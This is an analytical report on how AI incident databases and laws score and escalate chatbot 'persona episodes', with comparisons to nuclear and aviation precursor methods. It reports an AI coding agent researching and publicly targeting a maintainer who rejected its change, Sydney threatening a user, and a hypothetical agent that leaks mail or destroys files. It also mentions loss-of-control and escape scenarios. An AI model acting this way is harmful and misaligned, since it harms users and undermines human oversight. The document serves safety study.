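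A better test would compare the models and each original reviewer with the consensus of a separate group of reviewers. The initiative plans a study with more incidents and has suggested using more reviewers for each. It refined the instructions for the EU classification on the same ten incidents it used to measure performance, so it also intends to set aside some human-reviewed incidents to test the updated tool.

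The initiative ran each model three times on the same incidents. Across the five classifications, Opus 4.6 was the most consistent at 94 per cent. Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent at 69 per cent, although it had been among the best at matching the experts on severity. An incident scored by Haiku 4.5 could therefore get a different label on another run.

A program that gave every incident a 1 would be perfectly consistent but useless. In the example of 90 agreed 1s, it would match either rater in 95 cases with a kappa of 0, and both figures are higher than those for the two raters compared with each other. Matching human agreement is therefore not enough when nearly every score is the same. The program would have failed that test in the real pilot, where the reviewers' kappa was well above 0. The initiative warns that language models can crowd their ratings into a narrow part of a scale.

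### What a one-point error does to a low score

Mylius estimated from preliminary spot-checks in 2025 that about 20 per cent of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Some ratings differed by much more, and he could sometimes trace these larger differences to inconsistent or thin reports. Differences were more common in qualitative categories, which depend on the meaning of the text, than in quantitative ones. Toxic content is qualitative, and so is psychological harm unless the scale specifies what to measure.

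This was a rough estimate for an earlier version of the tool. A one-point error would not cause a rude message to be scored as a catastrophe, but it matters much more when the aim is to find the worst of many minor incidents.

Suppose human reviewers would score 90 incidents as 1 and another ten as 2. A tool scores 80 per cent of each group correctly and misses the rest by one point. Because 1 is the lowest score, the 18 incidents it gets wrong in the first group all receive a 2. It also correctly gives a 2 to eight incidents in the second group. The tool therefore scores 26 incidents as 2, but reviewers would give that score to only eight of them, fewer than a third.

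A score of 2 for the message to Reddy would therefore be weak evidence that it was worse than an incident scored 1. A reader could reasonably group the two lowest levels together and use the reports for finer comparisons. A 5 is more reliable in one respect, because raters are unlikely to confuse a large number of deaths with an inconvenience.

Severity ratings would benefit from better records of uncertainty. Paeth and colleagues describe Goals, Methods, and Failures, another taxonomy used in AIID, in which annotators mark each suggested cause of a failure as "known" or "potential" and save the passages that support their choice. MIT's tool already produces a confidence rating for each incident, based on whether the reports contain enough information. For persona episodes, a separate confidence rating for each type of harm would be more useful, because an article can describe a chatbot's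 threats in full without mentioning how the recipient felt.

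## Whether a low score hides an episode

A severity score can be accurate and still cause trouble if it keeps an episode away from people who ought to know about it. The complaint that low scores "hide" persona episodes could mean any of these things:

- the episodes never enter a database;
- they enter one but drop out of views that readers filter or sort by severity;
- they fall below the level of harm at which the law requires a report;
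- nobody adds up small episodes that keep happening.

Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

### Episodes that never enter a database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has entries for all five episodes, so in this sense the complaint is wrong about them. But they are a poor sample, because they became famous through the press and AIID's editors rely heavily on the press. An episode that journalists missed would probably be missing from the database too.

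Raters score only events that are already in a database, so a low score cannot keep an episode out. An episode can still be left out because it involves too little harm. AIID's editors reject cases of ordinary friction, and the OECD's monitor drops an event as "unrelated" if no article describes an incident or a hazard.

AIID had trouble with such cases early on. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, described a backlog of reports that did not meet the criteria for an incident but showed where AI might do harm. At least nine reports concerned facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors were waiting for a known misidentification before creating an incident record. McGregor and colleagues proposed the "issue" category so that the database would not lose such reports.

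Whether a persona episode stays visible probably depends more on publicity than on harm. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that AIID is likely to over-represent spectacular events, prominent companies and English-language reports. Sydney's conversation with Roose was spectacular, involved a prominent company and was reported in English. McGregor had already observed in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) that incidents with more reports tend to be more damaging or more sensational.

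Quiet episodes are much less likely to enter the databases. Suppose a chatbot sends a hostile message to 500 people in a year, and each of them has a one in 1,000 chance of prompting a news story. The probability of at least one story is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent, so the databases would probably have no record of the fault. These figures are invented, but something similar may have happened with Sydney, which had unsettled users months before Bing's launch, according to Mollman's report.

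### What publicity achieves without a score

Persona episodes are nevertheless among the AI failures most likely to be noticed. A chatbot that praises Hitler or declares its love for a user is newsworthy, and the user can document it with a screenshot.

Companies have also acted without waiting for a severity score. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day and capped Bing's conversations within days of Roose's session, and xAI deleted Grok's posts. A public tracker scores an incident after journalists have written about it, so a higher score could hardly have made these companies act sooner. On this view, the score is a label for researchers, and a low one doesn't keep the people who can fix the product from noticing the episode.

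This argument is good for the most publicized episodes but weaker for the others. Users had been reporting Gemini's self-deprecating loops for about two months before Google's product lead publicly called them a bug. Publicity doesn't reliably bring change either. The incidents Giskard's researchers collected were all public, and most led to no operational change.

A quick change may also leave the cause unexplained. Microsoft's cap on conversation length made Sydney's behaviour rarer, but outsiders learned little from it about what had produced that behaviour. And because journalists want novelty, a chatbot telling a student to die is news the first time, but the twentieth such message may not be, although it is better evidence that the fault persists.

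### Views filtered by severity

A low score can hide an episode in a filtered view. The preset search in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident table shows only incidents that score at least 4 in some category of harm. However, it is also limited to the malicious actors domain. Sydney, Tay and Grok are in the "discrimination and toxicity" domain, so the search would exclude them whatever their scores.

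A preset for the tracker's charts, also from MIT, is a better test. It applies the same minimum of 4 to every domain and shows each kind of risk as a proportion of the total. Neither episode would appear with the scores estimated earlier, 2 for Sydney and 3 for Grok. A rater could defensibly give Grok's posts a 4 for toxic content, and that episode would then appear, so a one-point difference in scoring can determine whether a reader sees it.

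The chart is useful for seeing which kinds of risk have caused severe harm, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know which kinds of failure are common. Suppose a database holds 100 incidents, 40 of them involving toxic content. If two of those 40 and 18 of the other 60 score at least 4, toxic content makes up 40 per cent of the database but only 10 per cent of the chart.

Anyone can see the low-scoring episodes by removing the filter. Another preset covers discrimination and toxicity with no minimum severity, and readers can set a threshold for one category at a time. Only people who look only at the severe cases will miss the episodes, though a busy official might well do that.

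### Legal reporting thresholds

Under Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, which DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes in its summary of the rules, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads directly or indirectly to any of the following:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
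- (c) infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's definition of risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, includes probability, but its reporting threshold depends only on what has already happened. A trivial episode that reveals a high risk therefore does not meet that threshold.

The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. A general chatbot for homework and conversation is unlikely to be high-risk, because that category depends largely on uses such as recruitment or medical devices.

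The reporting duty in the European Union's *Article 55* matters more for chatbots. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly the most capable models, whose failures could spread widely) to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission (2025) excluded this duty from its draft guidance on serious incidents, which covers only high-risk systems.

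Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises Commitment 9 of the Code. Signatories must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and file a final report within 60 days after that. They must also monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, so an AIID entry could prompt a company to investigate an episode that its staff had missed.

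*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 sets thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A chatbot could frighten a million people without coming near either threshold.

The dates below come from the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules. SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026.

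| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | High-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Applies from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Signatories | Serious incident | Published July 2025 |
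| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | Applies from 1 January 2026 |

None of these duties covered the five episodes when they happened. Four ended before the EU duty took effect on 2 August 2025. Gemini's loops continued for a few days after that date, but the duty at first applied only to newly released models, and Gemini was already in use.

If the episodes happened now, Grok's posts would be the most likely to qualify, and they would do so under the EU's rights clause. A lawyer would still have to identify an obligation in EU law that protects fundamental rights and show that the posts infringed it. Gomez and colleagues doubt that developers can apply this clause as it stands, because nobody has translated the relevant obligations into signs that developers could look for in their own data. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger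 an international response*, suggest choosing measurable substitutes in advance. For hate speech, one might count posts that call for violence against a protected group and stay public for more than an hour.

The message to Vidhay Reddy and Sydney's threats would probably not count as serious harm to health, since they caused a day of fear or a bad night. Reddy's case would be different if the message had put him in hospital. The few files that Gemini deleted do not amount to serious harm to property. The episodes also fall well below SB 53's numerical thresholds. The law covers a chatbot that deceives its developer to escape control, even if no one is injured, but no account describes a chatbot doing this.

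The public can still learn about an episode that falls below a legal threshold, but it loses the explanation. Journalists could print what Sydney wrote, for example, but could not find out why it wrote it. A report under the Code must include the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective action and a root cause analysis.

As a partial remedy, McGregor and colleagues suggested in 2022 that regulators keep a lower tier for reports that might not be incidents and waive penalties for companies that use it. A company could then disclose an episode before settling how to classify it.

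### A stress test of escalation rules

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether rules for escalating incidents catch the events they should. They wrote their own rules for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination, a higher bar than a report to a national regulator. An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. AI was a causal factor.
2. No exclusion applies, such as an existing legal exemption for military systems.
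3. The incident needs immediate escalation even without confirmed harm, because it involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or loss of the developer's control.
4. It shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case the assessor rates them as a group.
5. It caused a recognised type of harm, at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale.
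6. Containing it requires international coordination.
7. Permanent damage in one country has effects in others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a failure affecting other systems or countries.

An incident escalates if it meets the third criterion, or if it reaches level 4 and spreads across borders. Less severe incidents with cross-border relevance, and near misses that reveal a wider fault, lead to an "alert", which means sharing information or offering support. The assessor discards the rest.

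The team applied these rules to ten incidents.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage with Claude Code; mass production of sexualised images with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; Russian influence campaigns; Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert | Exposed database of an AI agent platform; coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
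| Discard | Alleged ricin plot with unconfirmed AI involvement; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

They also changed details of each incident, such as the number of countries affected or the data available to the developer, to find where the outcome would change. The paper gives outcomes for the ten original incidents but not for each variation.

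The psychological-harm case is the most relevant to low scores. It covered a pattern across several companies' chatbots that included reported hospitalisations and deaths but had no single triggering event. It scored 3 in several categories but did not reach 4 in any. Gomez and colleagues say this is because the scale's descriptions do not fit distress or emotional dependence, and because the scale has no way to combine scores from different categories. The case escalated only after they grouped the individual interactions and rated them as a whole.

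It is less clear how the grouping raised the case to level 4. The reasoning is easier to follow for Grok's sexualised images, which users produced at a rate of about 6,700 an hour at the peak. The team judged that one image might score 2 or 3, while millions would score 4 or 5. The paper gives no comparable explanation for psychological harm, so the result seems to rest on the assessors' judgement.

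Of the ten cases, the coding agent's is the most similar to a persona episode. After a maintainer rejected its proposed change to some software, the agent researched him and targeted him in public. The rules produced an alert without requiring severe harm, so an episode with a low severity score can still trigger an alert if the rules provide other grounds for one.

On the author's reading of the criteria, Grok's antisemitic posts would probably lead to an alert too, since Türkiye and Poland took action. The message to Reddy would lead to a discard unless Google found other messages with the same cause.

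The exercise is more useful for finding faults in rules than for showing that the new rules work, because the same people wrote and applied the criteria, chose the incidents and judged whether the outcomes were right. Gomez and colleagues accept that ten incidents cannot represent every kind of risk and that other assessors might decide differently. They recommend exercises with a wider range of participants.

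The ten incidents also don't show whether the rules would discard a trivial event, because the three that were discarded all seem to have failed on causation or scope. A cruder rule that escalated any large enough group of complaints would also have caught the psychological-harm case, but it would have escalated many that didn't warrant it.

### Standing conditions and OpenAI's figures

Most reporting rules are written for incidents that start, do harm and end. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for harms that are instead continuous, mild for most individuals and spread over a large population. A standing condition differs from an OECD hazard because the harm is already happening.

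Tay's and Grok's posts were discrete events, since each began and ended within days. Gemini's loops were closer to a standing condition because they recurred in unconnected sessions for about two months, though they did little or no harm. A chatbot that belittled a small share of its users every week would be a better example of a standing condition.

The paper's main example comes from OpenAI. Gomez and colleagues write that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation". This combines two categories that OpenAI reported separately. In its October 2025 post, OpenAI said that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent have conversations containing explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

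If 500,000 people are 0.07 per cent of weekly users, there are about 714 million weekly users, and 0.15 per cent of them is more than a million people. The two groups may overlap, so adding them could count some people twice.

Neither figure shows how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Some users would have had the same symptoms without it, and the chatbot may have helped some of them. Gomez and colleagues make a weaker claim when they treat the number as a harm that is already occurring, because supporting it would require a comparison with similar people who don't use ChatGPT. The figures also don't count persona episodes, since a chatbot can encourage a delusion while staying polite.

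Figures from different companies are also hard to combine. According to Gomez and colleagues, Anthropic found "severe disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in 1,000 of the Claude interactions it studied, and the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. That category overlaps with OpenAI's categories but does not match them.

### Grouping by cause and watching the rate

Gomez and colleagues propose grouping repeated incidents that occur within a set period and share a technical, capability or contextual cause. If xAI is right that a faulty update led to Grok's antisemitic posts, those posts shared a technical cause. Sydney's threats and declarations of love might share a contextual cause, since Microsoft linked the chatbot's odd replies to long sessions.

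This is compatible with Atherton and McGregor's rule that scale cannot substitute for harm, as long as each event did at least a little harm. SB 53 does not provide for adding small harms together because, as Gomez and colleagues point out, it refers to harm from "a single incident".

Grouping does not solve the problem of standing conditions. Harm that is always present in many countries would permanently meet the cross-border criteria, so the rules would produce an alert either every day or never. Gomez and colleagues therefore want a trigger that responds to an abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution. Banks do this with fraud. They expect some losses and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. To copy them, AI companies would have to agree on categories of harm, monitor them continuously and then set limits.

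Suppose a company normally finds 10 hostile messages a month in its logs and investigates if it finds 20 or more. If the messages occur independently (so that the monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution), chance alone would trigger an investigation about once every 290 months. If an update doubled the underlying rate, the company would have a 53 per cent chance of investigating in the first month.

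Rarer events are harder to monitor. If one message a month is normal and four prompt an investigation, a doubled rate would prompt one in only 14 per cent of months, and false alarms would occur about once every 53 months. This is why Gomez and colleagues doubt that the small number of recorded AI incidents can support reliable baselines.

Developers have far more data but the least incentive to report what they find, which Gomez and colleagues consider an argument for mandatory reporting. Counts of news stories are a poor replacement because journalists look for similar behaviour after a scandal like Grok's, so the number of stories can rise while the behaviour stays the same.

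### Variant records in AIID

AIID has a simpler way to record repetition. In 2022, McGregor and colleagues defined an "incident variant" as an incident that shares a known incident's causes and AI system and produces similar harms. Editors can collect variants under the original incident instead of investigating each one from scratch.

Paeth and colleagues consider such grouping increasingly important for popular language models, whose rare failures can still affect thousands of people.

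The 2022 proposal numbered each variant separately under the original incident. If Gemini told another student to die, for the same reason and with a similar effect, the case could be recorded as AIID:845.1, under the entry for the message to Reddy. Ten such records would show that the fault recurs, even if each had a severity score of 1 or 2.

AIID's rules limit what can be learned from variants about persona episodes. A variant has to be an incident in its own right, so a hostile message that the user ignored would not count. Variant records can therefore miss repeated behaviour that caused no harm. Editors also do not create a record for every post in a series, so Grok's many antisemitic replies in July 2025 are one incident.

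Editors must also know that the cause was similar. If the mechanism differs substantially or the system is unknown, Atherton and McGregor recommend linking the records as "related incidents" instead. A matching product name is weak evidence because, as they point out, a company can change a product substantially without renaming it. For example, a second message from Gemini two years after Reddy's might come from a very different model.

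Software could help find candidates. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) introduces the task of automatically linking new reports to existing AIID incidents with similar content. But two articles about a chatbot telling a student to die will resemble each other even if different companies made the chatbots, so an editor would still have to check which system was involved and what caused the episode.

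## How a minor event can warn of a serious one

Grouping repeated episodes can show that a fault persists, but a persistent fault may be harmless. An episode warns of something worse only if it is a precursor, meaning a minor event that raises the probability of a later serious one, usually because both share a cause. An event can be a precursor regardless of how much harm it did. Nuclear regulators and airlines already rate some events by what they could have led to, and trackers of AI incidents could borrow parts of their methods.

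### The probability of a hidden fault

Suppose that 1 per cent of chatbot systems have a serious hidden fault. Over a year, an odd episode occurs in 30 per cent of the faulty systems and in 5 per cent of the sound ones. Among 10,000 systems, 100 are faulty, and 30 of those produce an episode. Of the 9,900 sound systems, 495 do. That makes 525 systems with an episode, of which 30 are faulty, so seeing an episode raises the probability of a fault from 1 per cent to about 5.7 per cent. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

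P(fault | episode) = (0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.057

The calculation doesn't use the episode's severity. With the same three percentages, it would give the same answer whether the chatbot had threatened to kill someone or signed its messages with the wrong name.

The answer does depend on how often sound systems misbehave. The table keeps the other two figures fixed.

| Sound systems that produce an episode | Probability of a fault after an episode |
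|---|---|
| 30% | 1% |
| 5% | 5.7% |
| 1% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 75% |

An episode is worthless as a warning if harmless models produce episodes as often as dangerous ones. Arguing that a dangerous model would behave this way is therefore not enough, because a harmless model might too, and the warning is weaker the more often harmless models do.

About 5.7 per cent of systems with an episode are faulty, so about 94 of every 100 alarms are false, but the alarm can still be useful. An inspector who examined all 525 systems with an episode would find 30 faulty ones, while one who picked systems at random would have to examine about 3,000 to find as many. Examining only systems with an episode would miss the 70 of the 100 faulty systems that behaved normally all year. A system with no episode still has a 0.74 per cent probability of being faulty, so a clean record is only slightly reassuring.

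Severity can matter indirectly, when severe events are rarer in sound chatbots than minor ones. If sound chatbots are sometimes rude but almost never threaten to kill anyone, a death threat is better evidence of a fault than rudeness is. But some minor events could be rarer still. If sound chatbots hardly ever falsely claim to have saved a file, a chatbot that makes that claim might deserve more attention than one that insults people.

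A faulty system also may not cause an accident. Suppose a faulty system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in the following year, and a sound one has a 0.1 per cent chance. Seeing an episode then raises the probability of a serious accident from about 0.2 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. If the episode leads the developer to find and repair the fault, the probability falls instead.

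### Nuclear precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has looked for precursors through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme for more than four decades. In 1978 a committee reviewing the NRC's risk studies recommended making more use of data from operating plants. The NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

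The serious outcome in this programme is damage to a reactor's core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts estimate the probability of that outcome for two kinds of event. If something disturbed the plant, such as a sudden shutdown or a loss of outside power, they calculate the probability that the core would have been damaged given that disturbance and any equipment out of order. If equipment was out of order but nothing disturbed the plant, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

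An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million. At one in 10,000 it is an "important" precursor, and at one in 1,000 it is a "significant" one, which the NRC reports to Congress. The threshold for disturbances can be higher, depending on the plant, so that a routine shutdown with all the safety equipment working does not count.

In an invented nuclear plant, two emergency generators should start when outside power is lost. Each has a 2 per cent chance of failing, independently of the other. If both fail, the operators have a 10 per cent chance of not restoring power in time to prevent core damage. The probability of core damage after a power cut is therefore 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 4 in 100,000. If one generator is out of service for maintenance, the probability is 0.02 × 0.1, or 2 in 1,000, which is 50 times higher. In both cases the available equipment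 would probably work and nobody would be hurt, so a scale of actual harm would give the two power cuts the same score.

The NRC's list of significant precursors contains real events of this kind.

| Plant and year | What happened | Estimated probability of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 1985 | The main water supply to the steam generators failed, and an operator's error cut off the emergency supply | 1 in 100 |
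| Shearon Harris, 1991 | Failed valves and drain lines would have diverted emergency cooling water for a whole refuelling cycle | 6 in 1,000 |
| Wolf Creek, 1994 | Operators carried out two incompatible operations at once and drained 9,200 gallons of coolant into a tank | 3 in 1,000 |
| Catawba 2, 1996 | A storm cut off outside power, and a breaker left part of the emergency supply dead for over two hours | 2 in 1,000 |
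| Davis-Besse, 2002 | The reactor vessel's head had deteriorated, and debris might have blocked the backup cooling | 6 in 1,000 |

None of these events damaged a core. At Wolf Creek the operators recognised the problem immediately and closed a valve, and the coolant warmed by only 7 °F. The NRC's list includes only events without core damage, so it omits Three Mile Island, where the core was damaged.

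In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant disabled a great deal of equipment, but workers improvised repairs in time to prevent core damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the NRC later estimated a 39 per cent chance of core damage if another fire disabled as much equipment.

Analysts also look for failures that overlap. If a generator fails its monthly test, it may have been broken since the previous test. If the plant's other generator was in maintenance for five days of that month, the plant may have had no working generator on those days. Someone reading the two records separately would see only minor failures. The NRC's analysts can still miss some overlaps, because they normally look back no more than a year and plants do not usually have to report the failure of a single part of a duplicated system.

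The NRC's analysts know which equipment failed, and their figures estimate how close the plant came to core damage. The 5.7 per cent in the chatbot example is different because nobody knows whether there is a fault, and the episode is evidence that there might be. A strange message in a chat window may be unable to hurt anybody but still reveal a fault that matters elsewhere. A storm, on the other hand, may bring a well-run plant close to disaster without revealing anything wrong with how it is run.

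### Aviation's two questions

Airlines have a simpler way of estimating closeness. It is called event risk classification, and a working group known as ARMS published it in 2010. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), a guide from the United Nations' civil aviation agency, describes two questions that an assessor answers about an event:

- If the event had escalated into an accident, what would have been the most credible outcome?
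- How effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that accident?

A barrier is anything that could have stopped the event from getting worse, such as a controller's warning or a cockpit alarm. Suppose a mistaken instruction puts two airliners on course to collide. In one version, the controller notices with several minutes to spare. In another, the controller misses it, the alarm fails and a pilot happens to look up in time. Nobody is hurt in either version, but if either event had got worse, the most credible outcome would have been a collision that killed everyone. The second event gets a far higher rating because nothing dependable was left to prevent the collision.

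The answers place the event on a four-by-four grid of scores from 1 to 2,500. The lowest row has a single score because an event with no credible accident needs no further grading. An airline can add up the scores to track its risk over time. The scores rise exponentially, so an event scored 2,500 counts as much in the total as 2,500 events scored 1. An airline may change the range of scores and the boundaries of the green, yellow and red bands that indicate how tolerable a risk is.

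ICAO says that this method reduces subjectivity because the event has already happened, so the assessor does not have to guess how likely it was. Judging the barriers still takes expertise. The guide also lists serious limitations. An organisation needs a model of its own barriers before it can use the method, the underlying theory treats accidents as a linear sequence, and nobody has reviewed the process since 2010. ARMS designed the method only for aviation.

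The method needs some adjustment even within transport. Nisula (2015), in *Tapaus- ja ilmiöriskimenetelmät*, explains that Finland's transport safety agency had to tailor it because ARMS had devised its worked version for a single airline. The general approach is easier to transfer. *Event Risk Scoring*, by the risk-management company DNV, describes it as imagining a reasonably foreseeable accident and working out how close the real event came to that accident.

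### Reports from people who saw a near miss

Both methods depend on people reporting events that caused no serious harm. US law requires nuclear plants to report many of these events. Aviation relies partly on voluntary reports. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) count at least eight voluntary programmes at the US Federal Aviation Administration, for groups including pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers and technicians.

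Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely work well for both learning from incidents and holding companies responsible, because penalties discourage companies from reporting their mistakes candidly. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. An AI company might then describe a persona episode and its likely cause in one system without giving evidence against itself in the other, although companies would still be unlikely to report everything.

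It is better to collect reports from several groups of witnesses than from one. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that people reported 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Staff at the air traffic organisation submitted 7 per cent of the reports in the regulator's database and added details to another 7 per cent.

Analysts can estimate how often precursors really occur if they know what share of them people report. If the database held 910 collisions and the 91 per cent figure was right, about 1,000 occurred. A tracker that finds chatbot episodes in newspapers has no comparable figure, so it cannot supply the rate for sound systems that the chatbot calculation needs.

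### Heinrich's ratio

The best-known argument for watching minor events comes from factory safety. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar accidents caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. The approach suited its period. *Models and methods for collision analysis* describes another of Heinrich's ideas, his domino model, as typical of a time when investigators aimed to prevent all accidents.

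The ratio makes sense when the accidents are alike. If tiles keep falling from the same roof, most will miss everyone, some will graze a passer-by and occasionally one will fracture a skull. Repairing the roof prevents all three outcomes. Even a tile that hits nobody is useful evidence, because it fell for the same reason as a tile that kills someone.

People who apply the ratio to a whole workplace make the much stronger assumption that reducing minor accidents of any kind will reduce major ones. A chemical plant might have 300 minor injuries a year, 290 from slips and 10 from small leaks of flammable gas. Only the leaks can lead to an explosion. If a campaign for better footwear cuts injuries from slips to 90, while neglect of the pipes doubles those from leaks to 20, total injuries fall by nearly two thirds, to 110, but the danger of an explosion grows.

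Counting all the minor events together makes it look as if the plant has become safer, but dividing them by cause would reveal the problem immediately. The objection to Heinrich's ratio is therefore only to treating minor events as interchangeable, and it is still possible to learn from them.

### Texas City

The invented plant resembles a real one, BP's refinery in Texas City, where explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* explains that a tower overfilled with flammable liquid while workers were starting up a unit. Relief valves opened and sent the liquid into a drum whose stack was open to the air. The drum overflowed, liquid shot out of the stack and the vapour exploded. All the dead were in or around trailers that BP had put near the unit for contractors,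 one of them only 121 feet away.

The operators were using a badly misleading instrument. A caption in the CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) records that shortly after 1 p.m. the tower held 158 feet of liquid, while the control system indicated 7.9 feet.

BP's managers had also paid more attention to personal safety, which covers injuries such as those from slips and falls, than to process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials contained and under control. After the explosion, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five US refineries. Izundu reported the panel's finding that BP had significantly improved its personal injury rates and had mistaken this for evidence of acceptable process safety. The Department of Energy (2007) told its staff in an advisory about the accident that the injury figures had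 given BP "a false sense of confidence".

EHS Today's *CSB* quotes Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, as saying that injury rates measure individual safety on the shop floor but give no indication "whatsoever" of increasing risk within a facility.

She was right about the rates, but other minor events did give a warning. Between 1994 and 2004 the refinery had eight serious incidents involving the same blowdown system, the drum and stack from which the liquid escaped, and investigated only three. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) reports that the refinery had also had many releases of hazardous material, along with 23 deaths in the previous 30 years. So the refinery did not have a long record of safety, even though its injury rate was improving. Someone who had counted deaths over decades, or escapes of flammable liquid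 over months, would have had good reason to worry.

Texas City is a single case, and investigators who know the outcome of an accident can easily find warnings in it. But Insurance Journal (2012) reported that the Chemical Safety Board had found the same preoccupation with injury rates in several investigations. The article covered the board's study of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 people in 2010. The board thought that prompt checks on safety-critical equipment and the crew's response to problems in the well would have been better indicators in that case.

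After the Texas City refinery explosion, the oil industry developed a four-tier standard for process safety indicators, published in 2010. The upper two tiers are suitable for nationwide public reporting, while individual plants use the lower two internally. BP began to track fires, leaks, flammable gas releases and overdue inspections. Most of these hurt no one, but they could plausibly contribute to an explosion.

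Anyone who tracks persona episodes by counting how many people chatbots have upset could repeat BP's mistake. The count might fall because companies had made their products more polite, even as a fault that causes harmful actions became more common. It could also rise because of a harmless quirk. Whether persona episodes resemble slips or gas leaks depends on their causes, which can't be determined from an analogy with refineries or a count of upset users.

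### One threat, with and without tools

Under aviation's two questions, the rating of Sydney's threat against Marvin von Hagen depends little on what Sydney said. Sydney could do little besides search and write, but suppose von Hagen had the same exchange with an agent, a program that can act on a user's behalf, and it had access to his email and files.

The ratings below are illustrative and use invented levels, because nobody has adapted ARMS's grid to chatbots. A "minor" outcome is distress for a few days or a small loss, and a "major" one is lasting damage to someone's health, career or finances.

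| System | Most credible outcome if the event had escalated | Remaining barriers | Illustrative rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that can only search and write | Minor: the threats continue and frighten him | Effective: he can close the window, and the chatbot cannot pursue him | Low |
| Agent that can send email and delete files without asking | Major: it sends private messages to his employer or destroys his work | Minimal: he must notice and cut off its access in time | High |
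| The same agent, but he must approve every action | Major: as above | Effective, as long as he reads what he approves | Middling |

A scale of actual harm would give all three events the same score, provided that the agent did nothing and von Hagen reacted in the same way. The ratings differ because of what the system could have done next and what would have stopped it. They can reasonably be disputed. For example, the barrier against fright had arguably already failed when von Hagen read the message, which would raise the first rating a little. It is harder to argue that the first rating should be higher than the second.

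The agent's high rating also depends on the assumption that an agent that writes threats might carry them out. If hostile text proved unrelated to harmful action, the most credible outcome in every row would be fright, and all three ratings would be low.

Strictly, aviation's method allows only the first rating, because it applies to events that have occurred. ICAO also specifies that the score describes the risk of that one event, not of all similar events. Sydney's threat should therefore get a low rating, even if the same model might later power an agent. For a possibility like that, an airline would use ARMS's companion method for safety issues, which multiplies four factors: how often something triggers the sequence, how often the first set of barriers fails to stop it, how often recovery fails, and how large the losses would be.

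Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent turns hostile in one session in 100,000. It attempts something harmful in one of every 100 hostile sessions, and the user fails to stop one attempt in ten. That makes one harmful action per 100 million sessions, so if people use the agent 100 million times a month, the company should expect about one a month. Requiring approval from a more careful user, who misses only one attempt in 100, would reduce this to about one every ten months. A real estimate would need the actual figures, and the published accounts of Sydney contain none of them.

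### A separate field for potential severity

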